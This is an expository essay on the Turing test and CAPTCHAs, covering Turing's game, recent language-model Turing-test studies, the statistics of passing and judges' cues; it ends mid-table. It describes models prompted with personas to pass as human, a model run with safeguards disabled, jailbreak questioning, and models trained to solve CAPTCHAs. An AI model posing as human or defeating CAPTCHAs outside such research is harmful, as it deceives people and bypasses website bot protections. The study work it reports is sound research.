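# The Turing test and CAPTCHAs as measures of machine intelligence

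## The two tests and what they were designed to do

The Turing test, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, is a test of machine intelligence. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, then decides which is which. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from the human. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website gives its visitors to keep out automated programs. Software generates and grades the puzzle. Nearly everyone can solve it, but no current program can if it is well designed.

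Both tests distinguish people from machines, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often discuss them together. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), for example, treats both as tests of machine intelligence. Their inventors had different aims. Turing wanted to replace a philosophical question he considered hopeless, while the computer scientists behind the CAPTCHA wanted to stop programs from flooding online polls with votes and opening thousands of e-mail accounts.

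### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph. Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think", and if ordinary usage determines those definitions, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game whose outcome anyone could observe.

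The first version of the game has three human players and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, sits in another and knows them only as X and Y. C questions them both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks how long his hair is, he may reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help because the man can say the same. They answer by teleprinter, a typewriter that prints at the far end of a wire, so that C never hears their voices.

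Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?"

Read literally, the passage requires a machine to pass for a woman, and some commentators have read it that way. But later in the paper a man plays B, and in a 1952 radio discussion Turing described the machine's job as pretending to be a man. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, concluded that the machine probably has to imitate a human being, not specifically a woman. On Copeland's reading, the man-woman game sets the standard for scoring: the machine does well if interrogators err as often with it as with a man posing as a woman. The pass mark would then have to be measured by first running a good number of man-woman games.

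Turing also wanted the text channel to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones, and he saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial skin. The questions can cover almost any subject. His samples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the player declines, saying it never could write poetry), a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the player answers 105,621, but the correct total is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, though a slow and slightly wrong answer can help a machine pass as human. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts that in the 1952 discussion he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" of that kind.

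Turing himself raised the objection that the test is weighted against the machine. A man who tried to pass for a computer would give himself away at once by his arithmetic, but no one would conclude that he cannot think. A machine might likewise think in its own way and fail. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game satisfactorily. Passing the test is therefore supposed to be sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. For this reason the criterion cannot be a definition, although textbooks have often presented it as one. Turing told a radio audience in 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking."

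It is less clear how seriously Turing meant the game as a practical test. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, remembered the paper as more propaganda than philosophy, meant to make people take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. Gandy also remembered Turing reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

### The criterion and the forecast

Turing predicted in the paper that in about fifty years programmers would have computers playing the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He expected such a computer to need about a billion binary digits of storage, some six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester machine of his day.

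An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time. At 70%, interrogators still identify the machine more often than not, so Turing's forecast describes a machine that performs well but that people can tell from a human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes this prediction, which fixes the percentage, the duration and the number of exchanges, from the test, in which all three can be adjusted. The test could therefore be a good one even if Turing was badly wrong about the year 2000.

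Turing was wrong about the year 2000. The programs that competed for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, fell far short of his forecast, and fairly simple lines of questioning exposed them. Two years after the paper, he had given a much more cautious estimate on the radio, saying it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. In her IEEE Spectrum article, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot takes this as proof that he never expected a machine to pass around the end of the century. The two estimates are compatible if the 70% figure is the easier standard, as it appears to be, judging by the arithmetic.

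People who confuse the forecast with the test announce passes too early. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges at a competition. Some people then claimed it had passed the Turing test, presumably because 33% is more than the 30% of wrong identifications in the forecast. By that standard, a program called PC Therapist had already passed in 1991, when it fooled half of its judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses both results for the further reason that the trials were too small to show how an average interrogator would do.

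Authors disagree about what the pass mark should be instead, because Turing never set a duration for the game or a number of rounds. Proudfoot's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records three scoring rules in use. Some authors do use the 70% figure. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, and a third group compares the interrogator's accuracy with that in the man-woman game.

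### One witness or two

Turing called the parties being questioned "witnesses", and researchers have kept the word. In the three-party test, the 1950 version, the interrogator questions one human witness and one machine witness and must pick the human. In the two-party test, the interrogator questions a single witness and says whether it is a person or a machine.

The two-party form goes back to the 1952 broadcast, in which a jury replaces the lone interrogator. Each juror judges several times, sometimes facing a real man, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, according to a published summary of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). Turing noticed that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

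The opposite bias is just as harmful, because an interrogator who calls every witness human gives the machine a perfect score. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) cites an earlier two-party study in which interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4o model to be human 77% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same interrogators judged humans to be human. The three-party test removes this problem because every game has exactly one person and one machine, and the interrogator has to choose between them. It also lets the interrogator compare the machine with a real person rather than with a mental picture of how people talk. Jones and Bergen describe a machine that does well in the two-party test as easy to mistake for a human, and reserve "indistinguishable" for one that does well against a human witness.

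Researchers express the result as a win rate, the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Guessing produces a win rate of 50%. The version most researchers now regard as standard has three parties, uses ordinary members of the public as both interrogators and human witnesses, and lasts at most five minutes, a limit taken from Turing's forecast. Three large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue text, and usually trained further to follow instructions) have now reached 50% or more in this test when told what sort of person to pretend to be.

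### CAPTCHAs

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for Carnegie Mellon thousands of times. The next day students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes, Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues use the story to show why a website might need to know that a visitor is a person. Free e-mail services had a similar but more expensive problem with programs that registered accounts in bulk.

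The cryptographer Moni Naor had already proposed, in *Verification of a human in the loop*, that a web service give each user a small problem before processing a request, one that is easy for humans but that the best known programs get wrong reasonably often. The search engine AltaVista built the first working system, which used slightly distorted characters to stop programs from submitting web pages automatically. In 2000 the Carnegie Mellon group introduced the CAPTCHA under that name, which stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart.

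"Completely automated" means a program sets and marks the puzzle. "Public" means anyone may know how the program works. An attacker who reads the code still doesn't know the random choices behind each puzzle, so the security has to come from the difficulty of the task. Von Ahn and colleagues gave a formal definition that ties each CAPTCHA to a problem AI researchers agree is hard.

People often call the CAPTCHA a reverse Turing test because a machine does the judging. Its inventors avoided the phrase because it also refers to a game in which both players pretend to be computers. When the CAPTCHA was invented, programs could not judge a free conversation, so a CAPTCHA needs a task with an answer that the grader already has. The visitor cannot talk with the grader, and the website owner learns only whether the answer was acceptable.

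Yahoo showed a distorted word to people signing up for e-mail and asked them to type it. The grading program picked a word, drew it as an image, and bent the image until the letters leaned and stretched. It then compared what the visitor typed with the original word. The program didn't need to be able to read, because it made the picture from a word it already had. An attacking program had to work out the word from the picture, and software around 2000 did this much worse than people.

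Image grids came later. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a user study of Google's reCAPTCHA v2, dates their introduction in that system to 2014, as a fallback for visitors whom a simpler checkbox had not cleared. *Robot Visions* (2026) describes two layouts. In one, the visitor sees nine separate pictures in a three-by-three grid and has to select all those that show a given object, such as a bus. In some of these puzzles, a new picture replaces each correct one the visitor clicks, and the visitor continues until no buses remain. The other layout divides a single photograph into sixteen squares, and the visitor has to click every square that contains any part of the target, even just the edge of a motorcycle's wheel. Random clicking is unlikely to work, since nine tiles allow 512 different selections and sixteen allow 65,536.

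### Two pupils with the same mark

Suppose two pupils both score 80% on a mathematics exam. One had found the paper a week earlier and learned the answers, while the other was seeing the questions for the first time.

The two marks are equally accurate records of skill, meaning how well each pupil performs this task now. The pupils differ in prior knowledge and in the experience that produced it, since one spent a week with the answers and the other had a year of ordinary lessons. They may also differ in learning capacity, which is how much a pupil's skill on unfamiliar material improves with a given amount of experience. A teacher couldn't work that out from the two marks, and would have to give both pupils the same hour of instruction on a new topic and examine them before and after.

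In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) applied this distinction to machines. He argued that developers can give a system any level of skill at a task by using unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, and that its score then doesn't show how well it handles anything new. In people, skill is usually good evidence of ability. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it and could presumably learn other things too. With a chess program, programmers may have built in the skill.

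*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 4,000 CAPTCHA puzzles of 20 types, with each system looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A small open model solved 11.4% of them. After training on 12,000 other puzzles of the same types, with worked solutions, it solved 70.5%. Part of this gain came from submitting more answers, since before training it had submitted one for only about a fifth of the puzzles. The best of three commercial models, which the researchers had not trained, solved 69.2%, and people solved 94.1%. The two models' final scores are similar and don't reveal that the researchers trained only one of them on these types of puzzle. They also don't show whether the commercial model had seen many CAPTCHAs in its own training, which it may have.

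The same difficulty arises for a machine that wins Turing tests, and it raises three questions about both tests. What can we infer about a system from a pass, beyond the fact that an interrogator chose wrongly or a grader accepted an answer? Is a pass a sign of intelligence, as Turing thought? Does either test measure a quantity that one system can have more of than another? Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought that the Turing test does not, since in their view it tests for humanity instead of intelligence and gives no score.

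## Indistinguishability: what it takes to pass in conversation

In the three-party test, a machine is indistinguishable from a person if interrogators pick out the human no more often than they would by tossing a coin. A single wrong choice is almost no evidence of this, because an interrogator who guesses is wrong half the time even against a very poor machine. Indistinguishability depends on how often interrogators would choose wrongly over a very large number of games, which researchers have to estimate from the games they can run.

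The estimate also depends on who the interrogators are, which people serve as human witnesses, how long the games last and what instructions the machine has. If a machine wrote exactly as people write, no interrogator could beat chance. But interrogators can also fail to beat chance because they ask dull questions or give up early, and much of the argument over recent results is about whether that happened.

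### From the Loebner Prize to language models

The Loebner Prize began in 1991 with rules that made the game much easier for the programs. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that jurors could question each contestant on only one topic, which the contestant chose. They then ranked the contestants by how human they seemed, and the best program won a bronze medal even if it fooled nobody. Later the organisers offered $25,000 to any program that convinced half the jury. They reserved the top prize of $100,000 for a machine with a robotic body, partly because some chatbots had become better at the game without showing any capacity for thought. The contest adopted the three-party format in 2004. *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* (Biever, 2023) reports that the contest stopped after 2019 because its founder, Hugh Loebner,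 had died and the money had run out.

Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that made headlines in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian, and jurors who believed this would probably forgive clumsy answers. In a two-party test ten years later, Jones and Bergen had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a terse young person who used slang, misspelled words and didn't take the game very seriously. Temtsin and colleagues see a strong resemblance between the two characters. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, which some reports treated as a pass, but they judged the real humans to be human 67% of the time.

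A far larger two-party experiment, the online game "Human or Not?", attracted over 1.5 million players. Each chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a model, so the models passed as human about 40% of the time.

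Models of that generation did much worse in three-party tests. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and no time limit, and all but one of the interrogators identified the machine. They also ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, which Copeland's reading of Turing requires as the standard of comparison. Interrogators were right in 16 of those games, or 43%, which is not significantly different from guessing. The researchers concluded that 50% could serve as the pass mark, making the man-woman games unnecessary.

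The machine's instructions may not have been the best. The prompt required formal language, at most two sentences, and frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to write.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen preregistered their study, publishing their hypotheses before they collected the data. They recruited 126 undergraduates through the psychology department at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator typed to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes before choosing which one was human. A typical conversation lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, about four from each side.

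The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All the language models received instructions saying that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also received background information that a participant would have, such as recent news and, for the student games, the current psychology courses. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had a persona prompt, which instructed them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, so the main experiment tested the strongest combinations they had found.

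The table gives the win rates over 1,023 games.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without one, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although both are far more capable. The test was therefore passed by a model together with a page of instructions. Jones and Bergen do not think this weakens the result, since every program needs some kind of instructions, and a language model with none would simply fail by saying it is an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so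 that it needed no prompt. Still, the models without a persona had been told the goal and could not work out how to reach it.

Every machine in the table won less often against the undergraduates than against the Prolific participants. LLaMa lost most of its games against the undergraduates but won most of those against the others. The undergraduates were questioning fellow students, so they could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang.

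Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games, which is an awkward result for a test of indistinguishability. They could plainly distinguish it from people but drew the wrong conclusion, so reversing their verdicts would have identified the machine in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because the test measures only whether interrogators can reliably identify the human. They point out that people also differ in how human they seem on a screen, so if two people competed as witnesses, one might well win more often than the other. On this view, a machine that beats the average person is like an unusually convincing person. That seems a reasonable way to score Turing's game, but "indistinguishable" then describes GPT-4.5's result only loosely and fits LLaMa's better.

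A third experiment lengthened the games to 15 minutes and did not let interrogators stop early. By then OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona prompt. In 396 games with 205 new Prolific participants, GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Conversations now had a median of 22 messages.

### Passing as a null result

When the pass mark for the Turing test is 50%, the usual statistical procedure starts by assuming that interrogators are guessing (the null hypothesis). The machine passes unless the results would be surprising under that assumption. But small experiments rarely produce results surprising enough to rule anything out. For example, getting six heads in ten coin tosses doesn't show that the coin is biased, but it is weak evidence that the coin is fair, since a coin that lands heads 70% of the time would often give the same result. A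 researcher could therefore help a bad machine to pass by running fewer games.

In Jones and Bergen's data, for example, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of 76 games with Prolific participants, which is not significantly below 50%. It won 28% of 65 games with undergraduates, which is significantly below 50%. By the usual procedure, the same model with nearly the same prompt passed once and failed once. Jones and Bergen sensibly concluded that it did not pass robustly.

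A Finnish experiment shows how uncertain a pass can be. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They predicted that it would fail, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and because spoken and texted Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. They gave the model the description of the experiment that human participants received and asked it to write a suitable prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. They made one addition to that prompt, which kept the model's answers about as long as the human's.

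Each of the 36 people who completed the experiment was the interrogator in one game and, at the same time, the human witness in another. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 had so little confidence that the researchers counted them as undecided. The model passed because the verdicts did not differ significantly from chance, the criterion Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance.

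If we score each correct verdict as 1, each wrong one as −1 and each undecided one as 0, the mean is (17 − 16)/36, or about 0.03. Guessing would give an expected mean of 0. The standard deviation is 0.97, so the standard error is 0.97/√36, or 0.16. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean, from −0.30 to 0.36. If we split the undecided verdicts evenly between right and wrong, a mean score of *s* corresponds to a win rate of (1 − *s*)/2 for the machine, and the interval for the win rate runs from 32% to 65%.

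The experiment is therefore compatible with a model that interrogators judge to be the human well over half the time, and also with one they judge to be the human only a third of the time. GPT-4.5 without its persona scored 36% overall, which is too low to call it indistinguishable from a person but still falls inside the interval. Interrogators would have had to be right about 70% of the time for an experiment of this size to have about an 80% chance of detecting that they could tell the difference.

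Segersven and Henttonen also asked for a judgement after every question, and these 178 judgements allow a somewhat more precise estimate. The participants' average scores had a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.53, with an interval for the mean from about −0.21 to 0.15. Interrogators were therefore probably not much good at telling the two apart from individual answers, but this doesn't show how well they could do over a whole conversation.

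GPT-4.5 with its persona won 185 of 254 games, or 73%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 78%. If interrogators had been guessing, it would have won about 127. The difference is more than seven standard errors, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that they were guessing. GPT-4.5's result therefore doesn't depend on a failure to reject that hypothesis.

ELIZA's results help show whether the interrogators were trying. If most of them had picked at random, ELIZA would have won nearly half its games, but it won 23%. Random picking also pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it could raise a weak machine's score, but not to 73%. The Finnish experiment had no weak machine for comparison, and Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that their overall score cannot separate good imitation from poor judging. The ELIZA check is limited, though, because interrogators who can spot a 1960s chatbot may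 still miss a smaller difference between a person and a modern model.

An equivalence test would reverse the burden of proof. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the largest difference from 50% that is too small to matter, say ten percentage points. The null hypothesis becomes that the true win rate lies outside 40% to 60%, and the machine passes only if the data rule that out. To check, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval and sees whether all of it falls inside the range. A small experiment has a wide interval and fails. If the true win rate were exactly 50%, the researcher would need about 210 games for a good chance of showing equivalence within ten points, and about 860 to show it within five.

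GPT-4.5 would also fail this equivalence test, because it was picked as the human too often. If the aim is to find out whether a machine does at least about as well as a person, only the lower limit matters, and a machine passes if the data rule out a win rate below 40%. GPT-4.5 with its persona passes, with a lower bound of 68%, as do GPT-5 and LLaMa in the 15-minute games, at 53% and 49%. LLaMa's games with undergraduates fall short, at 37%, as does the Finnish result, at 35%. The ten-point margin is arbitrary, but an equivalence test at least requires the researcher to state it. Someone worried about fraud might choose a wider margin, since a program that fools a third of its targets is already dangerous.

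### Single answers and particular people

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, tested imitation in smaller tasks as well as in conversation. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. The three language tasks were captioning an image, naming a word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour of an image, listing objects in it, and moving the eyes over it. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 automated ones labelled finished answers as human or machine.

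The 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* scores judges by averaging the share of human answers they called human and the share of machine answers they called machine. A score of 1 means judges are always right, and guessing gives 0.5. Human judges correctly labelled 67% of human captions and 46% of machine captions, for an average of 0.57. Scores on the other five tasks were between 0.53 and 0.58. A judge who calls everything human also scores 0.5, so the researchers checked whether judges used both labels at similar rates, and they did.

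Zhang and colleagues describe the systems as close to passing, but the captions would fail under the usual procedure. With 22,680 judgements of captions, chance is not a plausible explanation for an accuracy of 57%. The Finnish experiment was probably too small to distinguish that accuracy from chance. A strict 50% criterion therefore fails a machine that people can barely detect if the experiment is large, and passes one they can detect fairly well if it is small.

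Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples did better than people on most of the tasks. On captions, one correctly labelled 72% of the human answers and 83% of the machine answers. Training explains part of this advantage. When the researchers gave the caption classifier only as many examples as human judges had seen in a short practice session, the humans did better. Even so, the machine captions differed from the human ones in ways that human readers mostly missed, which shows that a machine can be hard for people to distinguish from a person even when its text is different.

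These judges read conversations without asking questions. When Zhang and colleagues let judges question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo through a mobile app, the judges were right every time. The model sometimes refused to answer a question because it was an AI program, and its reply times and lengths also gave it away. In a follow-up with 28 participants, the researchers used LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, and judges began to make mistakes, though fewer as the conversations went on. The perfect score in the first study seems to have depended partly on the model identifying itself as an AI, which has little to do with how well it could have imitated a person.

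In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, the target is instead a particular person whom the interrogator knows. The interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with the target and an impersonator, and has to say which is the target. All three discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid off-topic personal questions, such as "What did I give you for your birthday?", because the answers would immediately reveal the target.

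In a test with ten groups of three acquaintances and no machines, interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%). This is hardly better than guessing, even though the participants all knew each other well and won money for a correct answer. The result may surprise people who wonder how anyone could fail to recognise a human in a five-minute chat.

The researchers then built an impersonator of their lead author from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a personality questionnaire, a short autobiography and about 434,000 messages from ten years of his chats. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that a machine was involved. When the system competed with a friend imitating the author, interrogators took the system for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. He was answering two chats at once, which may be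 why he lost some of them.

Neither result differs significantly from chance. By the criterion used in Finland, the system would have passed as indistinguishable from the author, since 13 out of 20 is well within what guessing produces. Wellyanto and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, but they say the study doesn't establish that the system loses to the author either. They treat both figures as suggestive. The interval for the system's win rate against him runs from 18% to 57%, which is too wide to show whether the imitation is poor or excellent.

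### Lay interrogators, low stakes and short games

Critics can accept the win rates and still argue that better interrogators would have caught the machines. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were members of the public who had five minutes of conversation and no financial incentive to be accurate.

Turing would probably not have minded the use of non-expert judges. Temtsin and colleagues note that in 1952 he wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines, and for that reason they excluded computer science and philosophy students from their own human-machine games. Still, an expert might notice things that a lay person misses. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, participants who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at finding the human. This is some evidence against the objection, but participants rated their own knowledge, and few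 of them are likely to have been specialists. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts for their language tasks. The experts recognised machine answers more often than other judges did, but were no better at recognising human ones. They only read finished answers, so the study didn't measure how much better they would be at choosing questions, where expertise might matter more.

There is less evidence on whether money would make interrogators more accurate. Jones and Bergen agree that rewards for accuracy might make interrogators more careful, and suggest trying them, along with practice games in which interrogators learn whether they were right. ELIZA's low score shows that most participants made some effort. The acquaintances in the Personal Imitation Game had money at stake and still did badly, but they had to tell one person from another, which may be harder than telling a person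 from a machine. Zhang and colleagues tried practice with feedback and found small gains that were not statistically significant.

The objection to short time limits has the most data behind it. Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit misreads Turing, who mentioned five minutes only in his forecast, and that it stops interrogators before they are satisfied. When their interrogators could choose when to stop, games with a machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five minutes. They recommend a limit of between 14 and 23 minutes for tests that use 50% as the pass mark. Yet in their own data the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, so it is doubtful that the extra time explains why interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo as a machine. The different model and the stiffer prompt are at least as likely explanations.

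The 15-minute replication falls just inside the recommended range, and both language models still won more than half their games, which answers the simplest form of the objection. There are still some signs that more time helps interrogators. With Prolific participants and the persona prompt, LLaMa won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute ones, while ELIZA dropped from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but both are in the direction expected if longer questioning exposes machines. Interrogators who spent longer on LLaMa in the five-minute games were also more often right.

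The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but interrogators asked an average of only five questions, fewer than in a typical 15-minute game in California. A longer game is a poor substitute for more questions, or for questions that build on earlier answers. Jones and Bergen propose tests of an hour or several hours as a next step, partly because a swindler who impersonates someone online may have to keep up the act for that long.

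## Humanlikeness and the part played by the judge

Interrogators may fail to pick out the human for three reasons. The machine may behave as people do, leaving no difference to detect. It may behave as the interrogator mistakenly expects people to behave. Or its messages may differ from human ones in ways that the interrogator misses.

A win rate doesn't separate how humanlike a witness is from what the interrogator expects. Jones and Bergen argue that the Turing test never measures humanlikeness directly, but measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or how badly it fits the interrogator's idea of an AI. Checking this requires the interrogators' questions and reasons as well as their verdicts.

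### What interrogators ask about

Turing imagined questions about poetry, chess and arithmetic. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, even counting questions about the news. They made small talk in 61%, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they simply asked whether the witness was human. (One game could count under several headings.)

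Interrogators most often based their verdicts on a witness's style of writing (27%) or the way the conversation went (23%), and many said only that they could tell. They were most often right when they relied on how a witness handled questions, or on something the witness did not know. One interrogator judged a witness human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Turing foresaw this for arithmetic, and his imagined player gives a slow, wrong answer. A language model has to hide its knowledge of nearly every subject. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test is increasingly measuring humanlikeness.

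Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few tried either. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models are trained on a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love. Jones and Bergen warn that the unusual tactics may not explain this success, because the interrogators who used them may have been more skilful. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants with every strategy but one, so results depended on the interrogator as well as the strategy.

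### How a machine can seem more human than people

A machine can be judged human more often than the real people it competes against if it exaggerates a human trait. Suppose that half of all people use slang in a short chat, and that an interrogator always picks the witness who uses slang as the human, tossing a coin if both do or neither does. A machine that behaves like people, using slang in half of its games, wins 50% of them. One that always uses slang wins 75%, because it wins every game in which the human doesn't use slang and half of the rest. One that never uses slang wins 25%.

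*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the preprint of Jones and Bergen's study, prints the persona prompt in full. The character is an introverted 19-year-old who doesn't try very hard to seem human and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. The model must never end a sentence with a full stop or use an apostrophe in a contraction, and most of its replies should be under five words. The researchers' software also delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character to resemble typing. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had played the same character.

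Jones and Bergen nevertheless doubt that surface tricks alone could win the game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person, not merely plausible. The slang example suggests that their doubt is too strong. If interrogators decide by style, they are comparing the machine's style with the real person's. But a model that talked nonsense or admitted to being an AI would lose whatever its style, so the models also needed to hold an ordinary conversation.

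In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen found a misleading cue of this kind. Sixteen of their participants, in 23 judgements, took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In one game, the interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, but the interrogator chose the other as human, citing a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

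In earlier imitation games, where people from one group posed as members of another, language was the most reliable cue because outsiders got the local style wrong. ChatGPT got it right, and the prompt it had written for itself asked for everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. Someone who assumed that the more colloquial answer came from the machine would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided cases. These interrogators noticed a real difference but took colloquial language as a sign of a human, which helped keep the overall result at chance. Those who looked for signs of a personal life, or for known weaknesses of language models, were right somewhat more often than wrong.

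### ELIZA and the opposite mistake

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) searches a message for keywords and fits pieces of it into ready-made replies. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, so it can respond to a remark about someone's mother by asking about the family, without any representation of what a mother is. People have still credited it with understanding, and researchers call this tendency to attribute human qualities to simple programs the ELIZA effect.

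The effect is a problem for the Turing test, since a machine might pass only because interrogators are gullible. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) gives this as the reason for including ELIZA among the witnesses.

Interrogators still judged ELIZA to be human in 23% of Jones and Bergen's games. One, who was 99% confident, credited it with "a sense of reasoning", which is the classic ELIZA effect. But many others judged it human because it was nothing like the AI they knew. They found it sarcastic, or thought that an AI would not be so rude. Another reasoned that the witness was not helping, "which AI doesn't know how to do". People who are used to ChatGPT expect a machine to be polite and helpful, which nobody did in 1966. ELIZA is neither, so it can now pass for human for a different reason.

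People also make the opposite mistake of taking a human for a machine. In the two-party games of *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators judged humans to be human only 66% of the time. Players of "Human or Not?" did so 73% of the time. In a three-party test the two mistakes always occur together, because picking the machine as the human means rejecting the person.

### Differences that judges miss

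*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding, the information in a text about who wrote it, from readout, the judge's use of that information. A judge may do no better than chance because the text lacks this information or because the judge fails to use it. To find out which, a researcher needs to know what the text contains as well as what the judge decided.

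The study used human and machine answers to eight short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each ending in a question about what a character thinks or intends. It included only correct answers, so that judges could not identify the author from a mistake in reasoning, and paired each machine answer with a human one. This gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5. Each of 3,824 people read one story and one pair of answers. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's, and all had to explain their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as judges, each assessing the pairs that contained answers from its own model generation.

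Zhao and colleagues scored judges by d-prime, a measure of how well someone tells two things apart that allows for a habit of favouring one response. Here the habit would be a preference for whichever answer comes first. The hit rate is how often judges say "first" when the answer they are looking for is first, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say "first" when it is second. Then

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

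where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who always says "first" has equal rates and a d-prime of 0, as does someone who guesses. A hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25% give 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35. A negative score means that the judge is systematically wrong.

| Judge | Pairs | Finding the AI's answer | Finding the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
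| People | Human and GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
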